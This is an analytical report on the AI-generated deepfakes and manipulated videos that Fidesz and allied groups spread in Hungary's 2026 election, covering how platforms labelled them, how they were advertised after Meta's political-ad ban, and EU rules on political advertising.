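# Hungary's 2026 election as a test of Europe's defences against AI-driven influence

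## The April 2026 election and why it was called a test for Europe

On 12 April 2026 Hungarians elected a new parliament, ending Viktor Orbán's sixteen-year rule. During the campaign his party, Fidesz, and allied organisations published AI-generated videos that drew millions of views on Facebook. Some showed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, saying things he had never said. One showed a Hungarian soldier being executed in a war. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Budapest research institute Political Capital, concluded that no other EU country had yet seen government actors spread deepfakes on such a scale.

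Hungary is in the European Union, so EU law on online platforms and political advertising applied to the campaign. Several writers called the election a stress test or a laboratory and urged other Europeans to watch it closely.

### Orbán, Magyar and the media

Orbán first led the government from 1998 to 2002 and returned to office in 2010 (Quint, 2026, *Ungarn vor der Wahl*). For most of the time since then he had no credible opponent. That changed in the spring of 2024, when Magyar, a little-known Fidesz insider and the former husband of a Fidesz minister, launched a protest movement. According to Szelényi (2026), in *New Tricks and AI Tools in Hungary’s High-Stakes Election*, Magyar's party, Tisza, caught up with Fidesz in the polls within months and led by ten to twelve points by January 2026. Fidesz responded with a smear campaign and two changes to the electoral law, which abolished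 the ceiling on campaign spending and redrew more than a third of the constituencies, disproportionately in opposition strongholds.

Magyar also had to campaign in a country where Fidesz and its allies dominated the media. Eastblog's *Hungary Ahead of the 2026 Elections*, a March 2026 post on a University of Vienna blog, describes public broadcasting as state propaganda and lists a few weeklies, one commercial television channel and a handful of online outlets as all that remained outside government influence. No independent national daily survived in print. In 2025 government-affiliated owners took over Blikk, the most widely read tabloid. Public money sustained much of this. According to Szelényi, the National Communication Office, which controls the advertising budgets of roughly 1,500 state institutions, has spent €4 billion on campaigns since 2015. Euractiv's *Ungarns Medien* reported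 that anonymous employees of the state news agency MTI had gathered evidence of manipulation over ten years in a 482-page dossier, which came out in August 2026, after the change of government.

International observers also criticised the conditions. Eoghan Murphy led the observation mission of ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). He said that candidates could campaign freely but that the framework "does not ensure a fair basis for contestants". His statement, in OSCE PA's *Hungary’s parliamentary elections* (2026), lists the misuse of government messaging and the removal of spending limits among the ruling party's advantages.

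Because Hungary had so little independent press and broadcasting left, Facebook mattered more there than in most countries. According to Eastblog, it is the most widely used social network in Hungary and a primary source of political information.

### The campaign and the result

Hungary's president called the election on 13 January 2026, according to Hispán's *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026). The official campaign opened on 21 February, fifty days before the vote, but the AI campaign was already several months old. *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, therefore starts its account in the last quarter of 2025. In October 2025 Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU, as Google had already decided to do, and Fidesz politicians posted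 several AI videos of Magyar. A few months earlier, the government's commissioner for artificial intelligence, László Palkovics, had said the technology had no place in a campaign, according to Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025).

About 8.1 million people were registered to vote, according to ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings* (2026). Turnout was 79.6 per cent, up from 70.2 per cent in 2022, and no earlier election since 1990 had passed 71 per cent, according to *Országgyűlési választások Magyarországon* (2026) by KSH, the national statistics office. The National Election Office published the final distribution of seats on 18 April, after counting postal and transferred ballots. The final seat numbers in the table come from bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026), and the party-list votes come from Daily News Hungary's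 *Hungary election 2026* (2026).

| Party | List votes | Share of list votes | Seats (of 199) | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 3,385,890 | 53.18% | 141 | 70.85% |
| Fidesz, with its ally KDNP | 2,458,337 | 38.61% | 52 | 26.13% |
| Mi Hazánk (Our Homeland, radical right) | 358,372 | 5.63% | 6 | 3.02% |

Voters fill 106 parliamentary seats in single-member constituencies and 93 from party lists. This system magnifies the largest party's lead, and Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) calls it heavily distorting. Before the vote, Szelényi cited preliminary modelling in which an opposition party might need around 55 per cent of the vote for a bare majority. Tisza won a majority large enough to change the constitution with less than that. The list votes, where Tisza led by 14.6 points, are therefore a better guide to whether the AI campaign moved voters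 than the far more lopsided division of seats.

### Deepfakes, artificial scenes and edited footage

News coverage often uses the word "deepfake" for everything Fidesz and its allies made with AI. Strictly, a deepfake is video, image or audio generated or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. On 28 October 2025 Balázs Orbán, the campaign director of Fidesz, posted a realistic clip of Magyar talking about pension cuts. Magyar had never made the statements, which Demény and colleagues trace to other people associated with Tisza. Two weeks earlier the Fidesz parliamentary group had posted real footage of Magyar on tour, altered with AI so that he seemed to smash a cardboard figure of the prime minister.

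An openly artificial AI video makes no serious attempt to pass for a recording. In a clip that Viktor Orbán shared in February 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, calls Magyar on a red telephone and tells him, in Hungarian, to send money to Ukraine. *Orbán campaigns with AI video*, in Daily News Hungary, likens the look of the scene, with its rain and lightning, to the film *Sin City*. Orbán stated in the caption that AI had produced the clip. It also meets the strict definition of a deepfake, because it puts words into the mouths of two real politicians. An ordinary viewer can be expected to recognise this clip as artificial, unlike the pension clip.

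How many viewers recognise such a video as AI-generated is open to dispute. The 33-second film of the soldier's execution shows only invented people, so it is an AI-generated video but not a deepfake. Specialists disagreed about how real it looked. Demény and colleagues call it "fully realistic", while the EDMO brief, which builds on the work of the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz, places it among content that is "quite clearly recognizable as AI". The fact-checkers decided not to check it.

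Manipulative editing does not require AI. Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, Tisza's defence expert and a former chief of the general staff, had said that Hungary was not in a situation where it should reintroduce compulsory military service. The youth wing of Fidesz cut the start of the sentence, leaving what sounded like a call for conscription. The government later repeated the truncated quotation in a pamphlet for pensioners. In February 2026 the foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, joined two sentences from different parts of a speech by Mark Rutte, the secretary-general of NATO. The edit made Rutte seem to promise troops for Ukraine immediately, but he had been speaking about peacekeepers after a peace agreement.

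Campaigners also combined these methods. The National Resistance Movement, a campaign organisation allied with Fidesz, made an AI video in which Magyar and Ruszin-Szendi break into a young couple's home and drag the man off to the army. It inserted the truncated conscription quotation into the scene. Pro-government media also distorted a remark by the Tisza politician István Kapitány, and a Fidesz politician then made an AI video of Kapitány saying the distorted version.

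EDMO's brief describes AI as the most striking novelty of the campaign, but it ranks the manipulative editing and presentation of videos as the government side's most important technique for spreading falsehoods. Two Lakmusz journalists, Fülöp and Teczár (2026), also warn against equating AI content with disinformation in *Orbán’s Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick*. A duty to label AI content does nothing about a real video edited to remove the first half of a sentence, though a fact-checker can refute that edit by playing the whole recording. Fact-checkers can't use this method on an AI-generated scene that nobody presents as real, because there is no original recording.

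### Who called it a test

Szelényi, a former member of the Hungarian parliament who works at the Central European University, wrote in January 2026 that the government's methods were "a laboratory of electoral manipulation" and deserved attention across Europe. Besides AI, Szelényi listed the changes to the electoral law, handouts to chosen groups of voters, state advertising money and training camps for online activists.

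In March the Vienna blog called the election "a stress test" of elections held where a government has captured the media and algorithms steer political communication. It discussed deepfakes alongside automated accounts and coordinated networks of activists. The blog addressed Austrian readers and argued that Hungary was not an outlier. It compared the election with Austria's in 2024, when toxic content and conspiracy stories spread through social media and messaging services, and with Romania's 2025 presidential election, which it cited as proof that AI-assisted disinformation and foreign interference were no longer abstract risks.

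AI became the central concern only in texts written after the vote. Krekó, Demény and colleagues, in *Hungary’s 2026 Election*, wrote that the election had "served as a laboratory for election manipulation" and that illiberal leaders elsewhere could copy the techniques. EDMO published the post in its newsletter as its authors' view, not necessarily EDMO's own. Political Capital's *Lessons from Hungary’s 2026 election campaign* (2026) goes further, suggesting that this may have been "the first post-reality campaign". These two texts and *Synthetic Influence* come largely from the same circle of researchers, so they are closer to one informed opinion than to three separate ones. The claim that Hungary's case was unmatched in the EU rests on a catalogue of Hungarian videos and a selection of episodes from abroad. *Synthetic Influence* does not count government deepfakes by country, and its catalogue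 includes videos, such as the soldier film, that are not strictly deepfakes.

The terms "laboratory" and "stress test" describe different kinds of test. If the election was a laboratory, Fidesz was running the experiment, and the question is whether its methods win elections and whether others will imitate them. A stress test examines whether laws, platforms, fact-checkers and voters can withstand such methods. Orbán's defeat is evidence against the methods, but the defences could still have failed if the videos circulated freely and people voted for Tisza anyway.

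Hungary was an unusually hard case for Europe's defences. According to EDMO, false claims that stay on the fringes in other European countries often enter the mainstream in Hungary through Fidesz, its proxy organisations and friendly media. The government, which would ordinarily help protect an election, was the main source of the problem. Hungary's experience may therefore be a poor guide for countries where the more likely attacker is a foreign intelligence service or a small party without a media empire.

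### What passing would mean

None of these statements sets a pass mark. A usable one has to break the test into separate checks, because a defence can succeed at one and fail at the next:

1. Did researchers, fact-checkers or platforms detect the content?
2. Did its publishers or the platforms label it as AI-generated or altered?
3. Did platforms remove content that broke their rules before it had spread?
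4. Did voters disbelieve it?
5. Did it leave votes unchanged?

Detection, labelling and removal are actions taken by companies, authorities and civil society. Whether voters were deceived and whether they changed their vote are two other questions.

All five checks suit a convincing deepfake of Magyar, but some do not suit other kinds of video. The red-telephone scene passes on detection, and probably on disbelief, almost by default. That means little, because its makers were hardly relying on anyone to believe the call was real. EDMO's brief reports experts' warnings that AI content can strongly affect viewers' emotions even when they know it is not real. Removal is an even less obvious goal for such a clip, because a politician may lawfully publish a crude fantasy about an opponent. The case for taking it down usually rested on the platform's ban on political advertising. An AI label is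 irrelevant to a manipulative edit.

Orbán's defeat does not by itself settle any of the first four questions. Any detection, labelling or removal of videos happened before the count, so that record would be the same if Fidesz had won. The record is mixed at best. EDMO found that Meta usually stopped prohibited political ads, but in many cases only after they had reached hundreds of thousands or even millions of voters.

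How people voted does not reliably show whether they disbelieved fabricated content. One voter could believe a fabricated clip and still choose Tisza because hospitals matter more to them than Ukraine, while another could recognise every fake and vote for Fidesz out of loyalty. Fülöp and Teczár similarly argue that people who supported Fidesz in 2022 might still believe some of its falsehoods about Ukraine but, after four years of war next door, find health care more pressing.

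The result bears on the fifth check, though less than the headlines suggested. Tisza finished about 928,000 list votes ahead. The AI campaign may have won Fidesz some votes, won none, or driven voters away, but any net gain was too small to close that gap. EDMO's *Orbán has been defeated, but what comes next?* (2026), published four days after the election, gave the people who counter disinformation "an important role" in the outcome. EDMO's own network did much of that work, and the article does not measure its effect. Fülöp and Teczár, who belong to the same network, are more cautious and consider it impossible to prove that disinformation, or its failure, decided an election.

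## The AI videos made for the government and the opposition

Demény and colleagues compiled the most complete list of the campaign's AI videos. They chose videos that reached many Facebook users or caused intense public debate, and recorded who posted each one, when, and how many plays it got. The table lists their main cases by date. "NEM" is the National Resistance Movement.

| Video | Publisher | Posted | Plays |
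|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon-style attack video | NEM | 10 October 2025 | 28 million |
| Zelensky presents the Tisza app | Viktor Orbán | 11 October 2025 | 1.2 million |
| Magyar smashes a cardboard Orbán | Fidesz parliamentary group | 13 October 2025 | 239,000 |
| Magyar in a straitjacket | NEM | 17 October 2025 | 7.4 million |
| Magyar talks about pension cuts | Balázs Orbán | 28 October 2025 | 500,000 |
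| Magyar and Ruszin-Szendi seize a conscript | NEM | 31 October 2025 | 10 million |
| Zelensky tracks users of the Tisza app | NEM | 6 November 2025 | 10 million |
| Von der Leyen directs Magyar's driving | NEM | 28 November 2025 | 9.2 million |
| "Tisza Santa Claus" brings harmful gifts | NEM | before Christmas 2025 | 17 million |
| Von der Leyen telephones Magyar | Viktor Orbán; NEM | 4 February 2026 | 1.8 million; 3.7 million |
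| Hungarians abroad say they will vote for Orbán (six videos) | Ellenszél | 4–7 February 2026 | 141,000–330,000 each |
| The soldier's execution | Fidesz Budapest; Fidesz | 18 and 19 February 2026 | 700,000; 818,000 |

NEM's videos account for about 85 million of these plays, and the posts by Fidesz and its politicians for about 5 million. The difference comes largely from advertising, which NEM bought for all its AI videos. Play counts also overstate how many people watched. The cartoon was played more than three times for every registered voter in Hungary. The Santa Claus video was played 17 million times, while its advertisements reached at least 1.9 million different accounts.

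### Invented scenes of war

The video of the soldier's execution opens with a little girl asking her mother when her father will come home. The mother, in tears, answers that he will come soon. The father then appears on a rainy battlefield, kneeling and blindfolded in Hungarian uniform, and someone shoots him in the head. At the end, a narrator gives the election date and calls Fidesz the safe choice.

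As Demény and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument of the film and the text posted with it was that Magyar had struck a deal with Manfred Weber, the German politician who leads the European People's Party, that Brussels wanted to send troops to the war, and that Magyar could not say no to Brussels. The argument concluded that a Tisza government would send Hungarian soldiers to die in Ukraine. Tisza had said that it would send neither troops nor weapons, according to Reuters' *Hungary opposition condemns Fidesz election video with fictitious execution scene* (2026). But because the argument was mostly a prediction, Tisza could not disprove it before the vote.

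Magyar called the film "sickening, unforgivable and deeply outrageous". Gergely Gulyás, Orbán's chief of staff, did not deny that its makers had used AI. He defended it by saying that more than a thousand people were being killed or seriously injured in Ukraine each day, and added: "What we see is the reality of the war." Reuters confirmed that the makers had used Google's AI models.

The film appeared on 18 February, three days before the official campaign opened, though some published accounts say January. Demény and colleagues link to the two Facebook posts and date them 18 and 19 February, and Reuters reported Magyar's protest on 19 February. Eurochild's *AI war video in Hungary's campaign sparks child rights concerns* (2026) also gives 18 February. Lakmusz's *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads* (2026) gives 18 January, and EDMO's brief, which relies on Lakmusz's work, also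 says January. But Lakmusz also found that most of a series of similar videos, which began on 3 January, had come out before the Fidesz film, which supports the February date.

An anonymous Facebook page called Not our war had posted that series. By 20 February it had published twelve AI videos, three of them twice. Together they drew 793,500 plays, although the page had only 338 followers. In one, a bridegroom puts on his wedding ring and the scene changes to the front, where he sets off a hand grenade and dies. In another, soldiers take a man away from his pregnant partner's medical check-up, and she later stands at his grave with the baby. A third follows a boy from his school graduation to his funeral, with the same white roses at both.

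None of the videos named a party, but one used the slogan of the Fidesz film, "War takes everything away", word for word, and the page shared its name with a campaign by Fidelitas, the youth wing of Fidesz. The president of Fidelitas followed the page, but Lakmusz found no official tie between the page and Fidesz. Most of the page's advertisements targeted a single constituency, where the justice minister was standing for re-election.

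Scenes like these had circulated since the previous summer. Telex's *Fidesz and AI* describes a video in which Ukrainian soldiers drag a man from his family and beat him to death. An administrator had posted it in the Warriors' Club, a Facebook group that Orbán founded. When Telex asked about it, the government's information centre replied that it was glad somebody had made the video. It linked the scene to József Sebestyén, a Hungarian man who it said had died in Ukraine during forced conscription. The government was using invented pictures to illustrate its account of an actual death. Gulyás later defended the execution film in a similar way, by citing real casualties.

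### Sketches with real politicians

The red-telephone scene shows an imagined future rather than claiming to show the war as it is. After von der Leyen asks for money for Ukraine, the AI-generated Magyar replies that the election must be won first and that everything will then be possible. A narrator concludes that "Péter cannot say no to them", which was also the slogan on Fidesz's posters and online advertisements. "For now, this is only the work of artificial intelligence", Orbán wrote when he posted the scene, according to Daily News Hungary, adding that it could become reality after a bad decision on 12 April. Two weeks later, Fidesz captioned the execution film in a similar way, calling the scene "only a nightmare now" and warning that Brussels was preparing to make it real. In both cases, Fidesz admitted that the images were not real but asked voters to believe the forecast.

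Two videos about Tisza's mobile app had more basis in fact. *AI-alapú manipuláció*, the Hungarian edition of the study by Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026), explains that data from the app was leaked or stolen in two incidents. Fidesz added the story that Ukrainians had developed the app and that the data had gone to Ukraine's leaders. In Orbán's video of 11 October, Volodymyr Zelensky advertises the app as fast and smart and promises that users' data is safe with him in Kyiv. NEM's version shows Zelensky following users' movements live on a screen. Few people would take either video for a leaked recording of him, but a viewer who had heard about the data leaks could still come away believing that Ukraine had the data.

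The other sketches were cruder. In one, von der Leyen sits beside Magyar in a car and orders him to steer towards war, Brussels and higher taxes. In another, a Santa Claus from Tisza brings each generation of a family something that will hurt them.

A sketch can also lose its context when others reuse it. In September 2025 the public broadcaster showed in its news an excerpt from a NEM video in which Magyar floats down the river Tisza in a bathtub. According to Telex, the excerpt showed an invented reporter interviewing an invented person about a tax increase that the Tisza party would supposedly introduce. The broadcaster did not tell viewers that AI had generated the interview.

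### The pension deepfake and Magyar's complaint

Balázs Orbán, who is not related to the former prime minister, posted the campaign's best-known realistic deepfake on 28 October 2025. The clip lasts 38 seconds, according to Reuters' *Hungary's opposition leader to file criminal complaint over alleged deepfake video* (2025). It appears to show Magyar talking about cutting pensions while standing at a lectern, as he did at many real events.

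The English edition of the Political Capital study describes the real speakers of these sentences as associated with Tisza, but the Hungarian edition more cautiously says they were at most loosely connected to the party. The clip therefore misled viewers both by attributing to Magyar words he had never spoken and by presenting outsiders' opinions as a party leader's policy. A correction that mentioned only the AI would not have addressed the second falsehood.

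Magyar announced a criminal complaint the next day. Reuters reported in February that he had filed it in October, accusing Balázs Orbán of impersonating him without acknowledging the use of deepfake technology. The outcome is unclear, as neither the Reuters report nor the May 2026 edition of the Political Capital study mentions a charge, dismissal or ruling.

Pro-government politicians and media made other realistic fakes. Balázs Orbán had already posted a scene in which a Tisza activist sends people from the party's own stall to the Fidesz stall. Telex judged the picture quality misleadingly high and thought the sound was mainly what gave it away. In March 2026 the Hungarian authorities stopped a Ukrainian van carrying cash and gold, and the pro-government outlet Ripost published an AI-generated photograph of the incident. According to EDMO's brief, the picture exaggerated the amount of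 money and made the arrested Ukrainian bank employees look like mafiosi.

### Ridicule, and a real voice in an invented scene

NEM's video of 17 October shows Magyar in a psychiatric isolation room, wearing a straitjacket and muttering incoherently. Demény and colleagues call it dehumanising. It contains hardly any claims that a fact-checker could test. The video was part of a wider effort to present Magyar as deluded, aggressive and a compulsive liar.

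The video of Magyar smashing a cardboard Orbán served the same purpose but was much more deceptive. Balázs Németh, the spokesman of the Fidesz parliamentary group, told viewers of his talk show that he was about to play an AI-generated video. He then discussed Magyar with his guest, a journalist from a pro-government channel. When the parliamentary group posted an excerpt from the show, it left out the announcement and added the comment that Magyar's nerves were wearing thin. Németh and his guest now seemed to be discussing a genuine recording. Magyar had taken a cardboard Orbán on stage at some rallies, which gave viewers who remembered it another reason to believe the video.

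The conscription video combined AI with a genuine recording. On 13 October Fidelitas launched a petition against compulsory military service and posted the truncated clip of Ruszin-Szendi on its website. Eighteen days later NEM used the same cut quotation in its AI scene of the two politicians seizing a conscript at home. Because the voice was authentic, viewers could accept it as proof even if they saw that the scene was invented. The video drew 10 million plays, twenty times as many as the pension deepfake.

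### The fabricated Tisza programme

One of the most far-reaching fabrications was a document of about 600 pages that supposedly contained Tisza's programme. The news site Index published an article based on it in late 2025. Pro-government media spread the alleged promises, which included an extra tax on pets, and the government built a campaign on them. Tisza filed a criminal complaint for defamation in early December.

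A court ruled on the matter in January 2026. Daily News Hungary's *Court ruling deals further blow to Fidesz campaign, Tisza leader Magyar claims* gives Magyar's account of the decision. He said the court heard Index's editor-in-chief, Zoltán Fekete-Szalóky, and Tisza's tax adviser, András Kármán, and confirmed that the document had no connection to Tisza. He said it also established that some references in the article were "hallucinated", meaning that an AI system had made up the sources. Magyar had an interest in the outcome, but Demény and colleagues also write that a court ruled the alleged plans for pension cuts and tax increases false.

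AI's share of the document is less certain. Krekó and colleagues call the whole programme "AI-written". The invented references that Magyar described are good evidence that someone used AI in preparing the material, but they do not show that AI wrote all 600 pages.

The campaign continued after the ruling. Krekó and colleagues report that a tabloid newspaper about the alleged promises went to every household in the country. It could reach people who never opened Facebook, including older voters, who would worry most about a story of pension cuts. The government had already mailed the truncated conscription quotation to pensioners in a pamphlet. Facebook's rules on advertising and AI labels did not apply to either mailing.

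### AI on the opposition side

The main opposition example came from Ellenszél, a news site with ties to the Democratic Coalition, a smaller left-wing party. In early February 2026, its Facebook page published six AI videos in which an interviewer asks ethnic Hungarians from abroad whether they will vote in the Hungarian election. They say they will, for Orbán or Fidesz, and each conversation ends in mocking laughter. At the time, the Democratic Coalition was campaigning, on billboards and elsewhere, to take the vote away from Hungarians living abroad.

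These videos were among the campaign's more deceptive AI content, although they showed only invented people. Demény and colleagues call them highly realistic and think they could stir resentment among opposition voters in Hungary. Street interviews are also familiar from the news, and these had no obvious signs of fabrication such as lightning or a red telephone. Lakmusz's *Fearmongering with AI-generated videos, manipulated speeches and Péter Magyar's Trump moment* reported on the videos and added that the Democratic Coalition exaggerated the growth in the number of registered voters abroad.

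Even if each of the six had reached the highest figure in the series, together they would have had under 2 million plays, compared with roughly 90 million for the pro-government videos in the table. EDMO also found no comparable volume of AI content from opposition parties.

There were isolated cases elsewhere. Bence Tordai, a member of parliament for the small opposition party Dialogue, shared a video claiming that the government planned a referendum to postpone the election. Telex reported that the video was made with AI, according to Daily News Hungary's *The Orbán Cabinet would like to postpone the 2026 elections*. The government dismissed the referendum claim as nonsense. Satirists, including the YouTube channel Éájország, also used AI to mock Fidesz, but without the advertising money behind NEM's videos.

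Demény and colleagues list no AI video from Tisza itself and name the Democratic Coalition as the only significant user of AI videos in the opposition. Their selection covers prominent videos, so Tisza may have made some that they did not list, but they would hardly have missed a large campaign. According to Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* (2026), Tisza relied instead on livestreams, longer videos and replies to users' comments. These drew more engagement than Fidesz's output, even though Fidesz published two to three times as much on some platforms. Magyar's top 50 Facebook posts drew 4.8 million interactions, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's.

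Magyar did make misleading claims without AI. In a February speech, he alleged that it was really Fidesz that wanted to bring back conscription. Lakmusz found no such initiative and thought Magyar was probably referring to a remark Orbán had made 25 years earlier, before Hungary abolished compulsory service.

### Were the videos labelled?

EDMO's brief describes the execution film and the telephone scene as unlabelled, while Daily News Hungary stresses that Orbán openly presented the telephone scene as AI work. Both descriptions can be correct, because a publisher can disclose AI through Facebook's label, in words on the picture, or in the text of the post, and some of these are easier for viewers to miss than others.

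Telex documented the differences in labelling in October 2025. When it asked Balázs Orbán why his video of the Tisza activist had no label, his office sent a screenshot showing that it did. The small "MI-infó" tag (MI is the Hungarian abbreviation for AI) appeared in Facebook's mobile app but not in a web browser. Gulyás posted a clip of Magyar raging at a computer, with "AI-generated video" written on the frames so that the label would remain if someone copied the file. The parliamentary group put no notice on the cardboard video. Balázs Hidvéghi, a Fidesz politician, labelled his deepfake of István Kapitány, but EDMO found the label inconspicuous. Demény and colleagues mention a disclosure for the telephone scene only in Orbán's post. NEM's copy drew twice as many plays.

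Fidesz and its allies did not label their AI videos consistently. Reuters reported in February that some of the party's AI videos were labelled and some were not. In October 2025 Columbia Gorge News, a local American newspaper, carried a report that described NEM's videos of Magyar as "mostly unlabelled".

Facebook's owner, Meta, did not consider a label necessary in every case either. On 4 November 2025 a Hungarian political page posted an eight-second AI clip of Magyar complaining in an exaggerated way about automated campaign calls. It had more than 100,000 views and 209 users reported it, but Meta left it online after an automated decision. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026), Meta later said the clip would not have merited a label even if its policy staff had seen it, because it seemed comic and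 appeared "well in advance of a critical event", meaning the April election. The board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took up the case in April but dropped it in May, after the user deleted the post. Most of the videos in the table also date from the autumn, so Meta's reasoning about timing would have applied to them too.

### Recognisable, but still persuasive?

Lakmusz thought that most of this content was unlikely to deceive people, because they could easily tell it was AI. The play counts largely support that view. The pension deepfake and the cardboard video, the two realistic fakes of Magyar in the table, drew fewer than 750,000 plays between them, less than one per cent of the pro-government total. Nearly all the other plays were of cartoons, puppet scenes and other obvious inventions. The execution film, with 1.5 million plays, is the most contentious case, but even there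 a viewer could find the pictures lifelike and still understand that no Hungarian soldier had died this way.

Palkovics, the government's commissioner for AI, made a similar argument in its defence, saying that everyone could see the videos were AI-generated. Telex rejected this, pointing to comments under the posts from people who had not noticed. Those comments disprove his claim, though they do not show how common such mistakes were. Telex also suspected that Fidesz was targeting people who would not notice or would not care, mainly pensioners among the party's most loyal supporters.

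Telex also explained how a fake video can help its makers even when it doesn't fool the viewer. Its example was a video in which Magyar laughs as he cuts through Hungary's border fence. Some people might believe it, and others might only hear from a neighbour that Magyar had cut the fence and that there was a video of it. Still others would know it was fake but feel that it was just the sort of thing he would do.

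The last of these reactions is closest to Political Capital's concern. Demény and colleagues argue that vivid images stir fear or anger and continue to shape opinions after people learn that they are false. They draw on psychological research and experiments with other deepfakes, but did not test the Hungarian videos. Their argument makes an effect plausible but does not show how large it was or whether disgust at the videos outweighed it. After the election, the same researchers moved somewhat closer to Lakmusz's position. Krekó and colleagues proposed treating everyday AI imagery more leniently than deepfakes that mislead voters about an opponent's statements or plans. They considered the intent to deceive the crucial difference.

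The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Lakmusz was judging whether people mistook the pictures for recordings, while Political Capital was judging whether the pictures influenced them. A survey by the 21 Research Centre, which Reuters cited in its report on the execution film, illustrates the difference. It found that 23 per cent of voters, and 57 per cent of Fidesz voters, believed Tisza would lead Hungary into the war. The centre published these figures the day after the film first appeared, so the film can hardly have created the belief, but it gave a frightening picture of what most Fidesz voters already believed.

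## How AI videos ran as paid advertising after political ads were banned

Every NEM video in the table above ran as paid advertising on Facebook after Meta stopped accepting political advertisements. *The Houdini Ads*, a post by Krekó and Molnár on EDMO's website, compares videos with and without advertising between October and mid-February. The four most popular advertised videos drew at least 10 million views each, while comparable videos without advertising drew between 14,000 and 57,000. Even if NEM chose to advertise the videos it thought most likely to succeed, that would hardly explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

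### What the TTPA requires

EU law did not ban these advertisements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), known as the TTPA, allows political advertising and does not govern its content. Under the TTPA, a party may pay to show an invented scene about an opponent if voters can find out who paid for it, how much it cost and whether it was targeted at them.

The definition of political advertising covers anything a political actor publishes, unless it is purely private or commercial, and any message "liable and designed" to influence an election, whoever publishes it. Political actors include parties, candidates and organisations connected with a party's activities. A company deciding whether a message is designed to influence an election has to consider its timing, context and audience as well as its words, so an advertisement can be political without naming a party.

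Advertisers must declare truthfully whether an advertisement is political. If it is, the company that publishes it must add a label naming the sponsor, anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and the election concerned. A longer notice gives the amount paid, whether the money was public or private, and whether the publisher stopped an earlier version for breaking the regulation. The largest platforms must keep all this in a public archive for seven years, and the information in the notice must stay available even if they remove the advertisement. In the last month before an election, they generally have 48 hours to deal with a complaint.

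The TTPA also restricts targeting with personal data. According to Mondaq's *New EU rules on transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the data must come from the person concerned, who must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The TTPA forbids profiling people by sensitive data, such as their political opinions.

### Why Google and Meta left the market

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertising in the EU rather than apply these rules. *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024) gives three reasons. The definition of political advertising covered too many issues for Google to identify the advertisements reliably at scale, there was no dependable list of every local and regional election in 27 countries, and technical guidance might arrive only months before the rules applied. The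 Commission published its guidelines even later than Google had feared, on 8 October 2025, two days before the regulation applied in full, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would follow. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), it complained mainly about the limits on targeting, which it said would make advertisements less relevant to people. Politicians could still post whatever they liked, but they could not pay Meta to spread it further. Google ended political advertising in the EU on 22 September and Meta on 6 October.

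*The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025), the Political Capital study on which the later post builds, points out that a platform that bans political advertisements still has to work out which ones are political. Both companies therefore still faced the task that Google had called difficult, even after leaving the market.

Until September 2025, researchers could track advertising spending week by week. Political Capital's *The government dominated social media advertising in Hungary again in 2025* put the total on Google and Meta at €10.6 million for the year up to 27 September. Fidesz, government bodies, friendly media and allied organisations paid 87 per cent of it, and all other parties and politicians paid 8 per cent. The public lost this information six months before the election, when Political Capital had to end its monitoring because the platforms no longer published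 usable figures.

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based group, covered the aftermath of the ban in three briefs for the European Commission, titled *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition*. In November 2025 it reported that Google had closed its archive of past political advertisements and moved 60 to 70 per cent of the major Hungarian parties' advertisements from the previous year into non-political categories, including "Home & Garden". Journalists had seen some political advertisements running after 22 September, but Google's records later gave that day as their end date.

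Meta merged its archive of political advertisements into its general advertising library, which gives spending and audience figures only for advertisements that Meta has classed as political. If Meta failed to recognise a political advertisement after the ban, the public could learn less about it than about one that had run legally a few months earlier.

### The path of one advertisement

Hunyadi and colleagues describe a NEM video that ran as 30 separate advertisements, identical except for their target audiences. It was probably the video showing Magyar and Ruszin-Szendi seizing a conscript, judging from the count in Demény and colleagues. Meta would have refused any advertisement declared as political, so NEM submitted these as ordinary ones, and Meta's filter let them through.

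Meta also checks advertisements after they start running. It stopped some advertisements with this video within an hour and left others up for several days. It eventually classed 21 as political and nine as non-political, although all 30 showed the same video.

Meta often acted only after an advertisement had reached its audience. NEM launched 76 advertisements for eight AI videos between 10 October and 4 December 2025, and Meta removed 47 of them. Ten of these had run for less than an hour, but eighteen had run for at least a week. The seven advertisements for the Santa Claus video had all finished before Meta decided they were political. Such a late decision still helps researchers, because Meta then publishes a spending range, but it cannot reduce the number of people who saw the video.

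Meta removed individual advertisements but did not bar the page from advertising, so NEM could try again. Political Capital observed that NEM repeatedly resubmitted removed advertisements with minor changes. EDMO found that Meta had been acting faster since October, but that an advertiser could still place the same advertisement "again and again".

The ads were able to run partly because they disguised their political content. In NEM's cartoon of 10 October, a fox warns animals on the banks of the river Tisza that they will have to pay a property tax. Hungarians would have recognised the reference to the Tisza party at once, but the cartoon names no politicians. The government seems to have adapted its campaign in a similar way. Its street posters against "Brussels' puppets" showed von der Leyen's face, but the version it advertised on Facebook did not.

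However, disguise does not explain all the failures. The straitjacket video was obviously political, and when NEM advertised the video of von der Leyen giving Magyar driving directions, all six versions ran for their full week. Hunyadi and colleagues suggest possible causes: flawed algorithms, reluctance to handle unusual formats, and too little investment in small markets with their own language.

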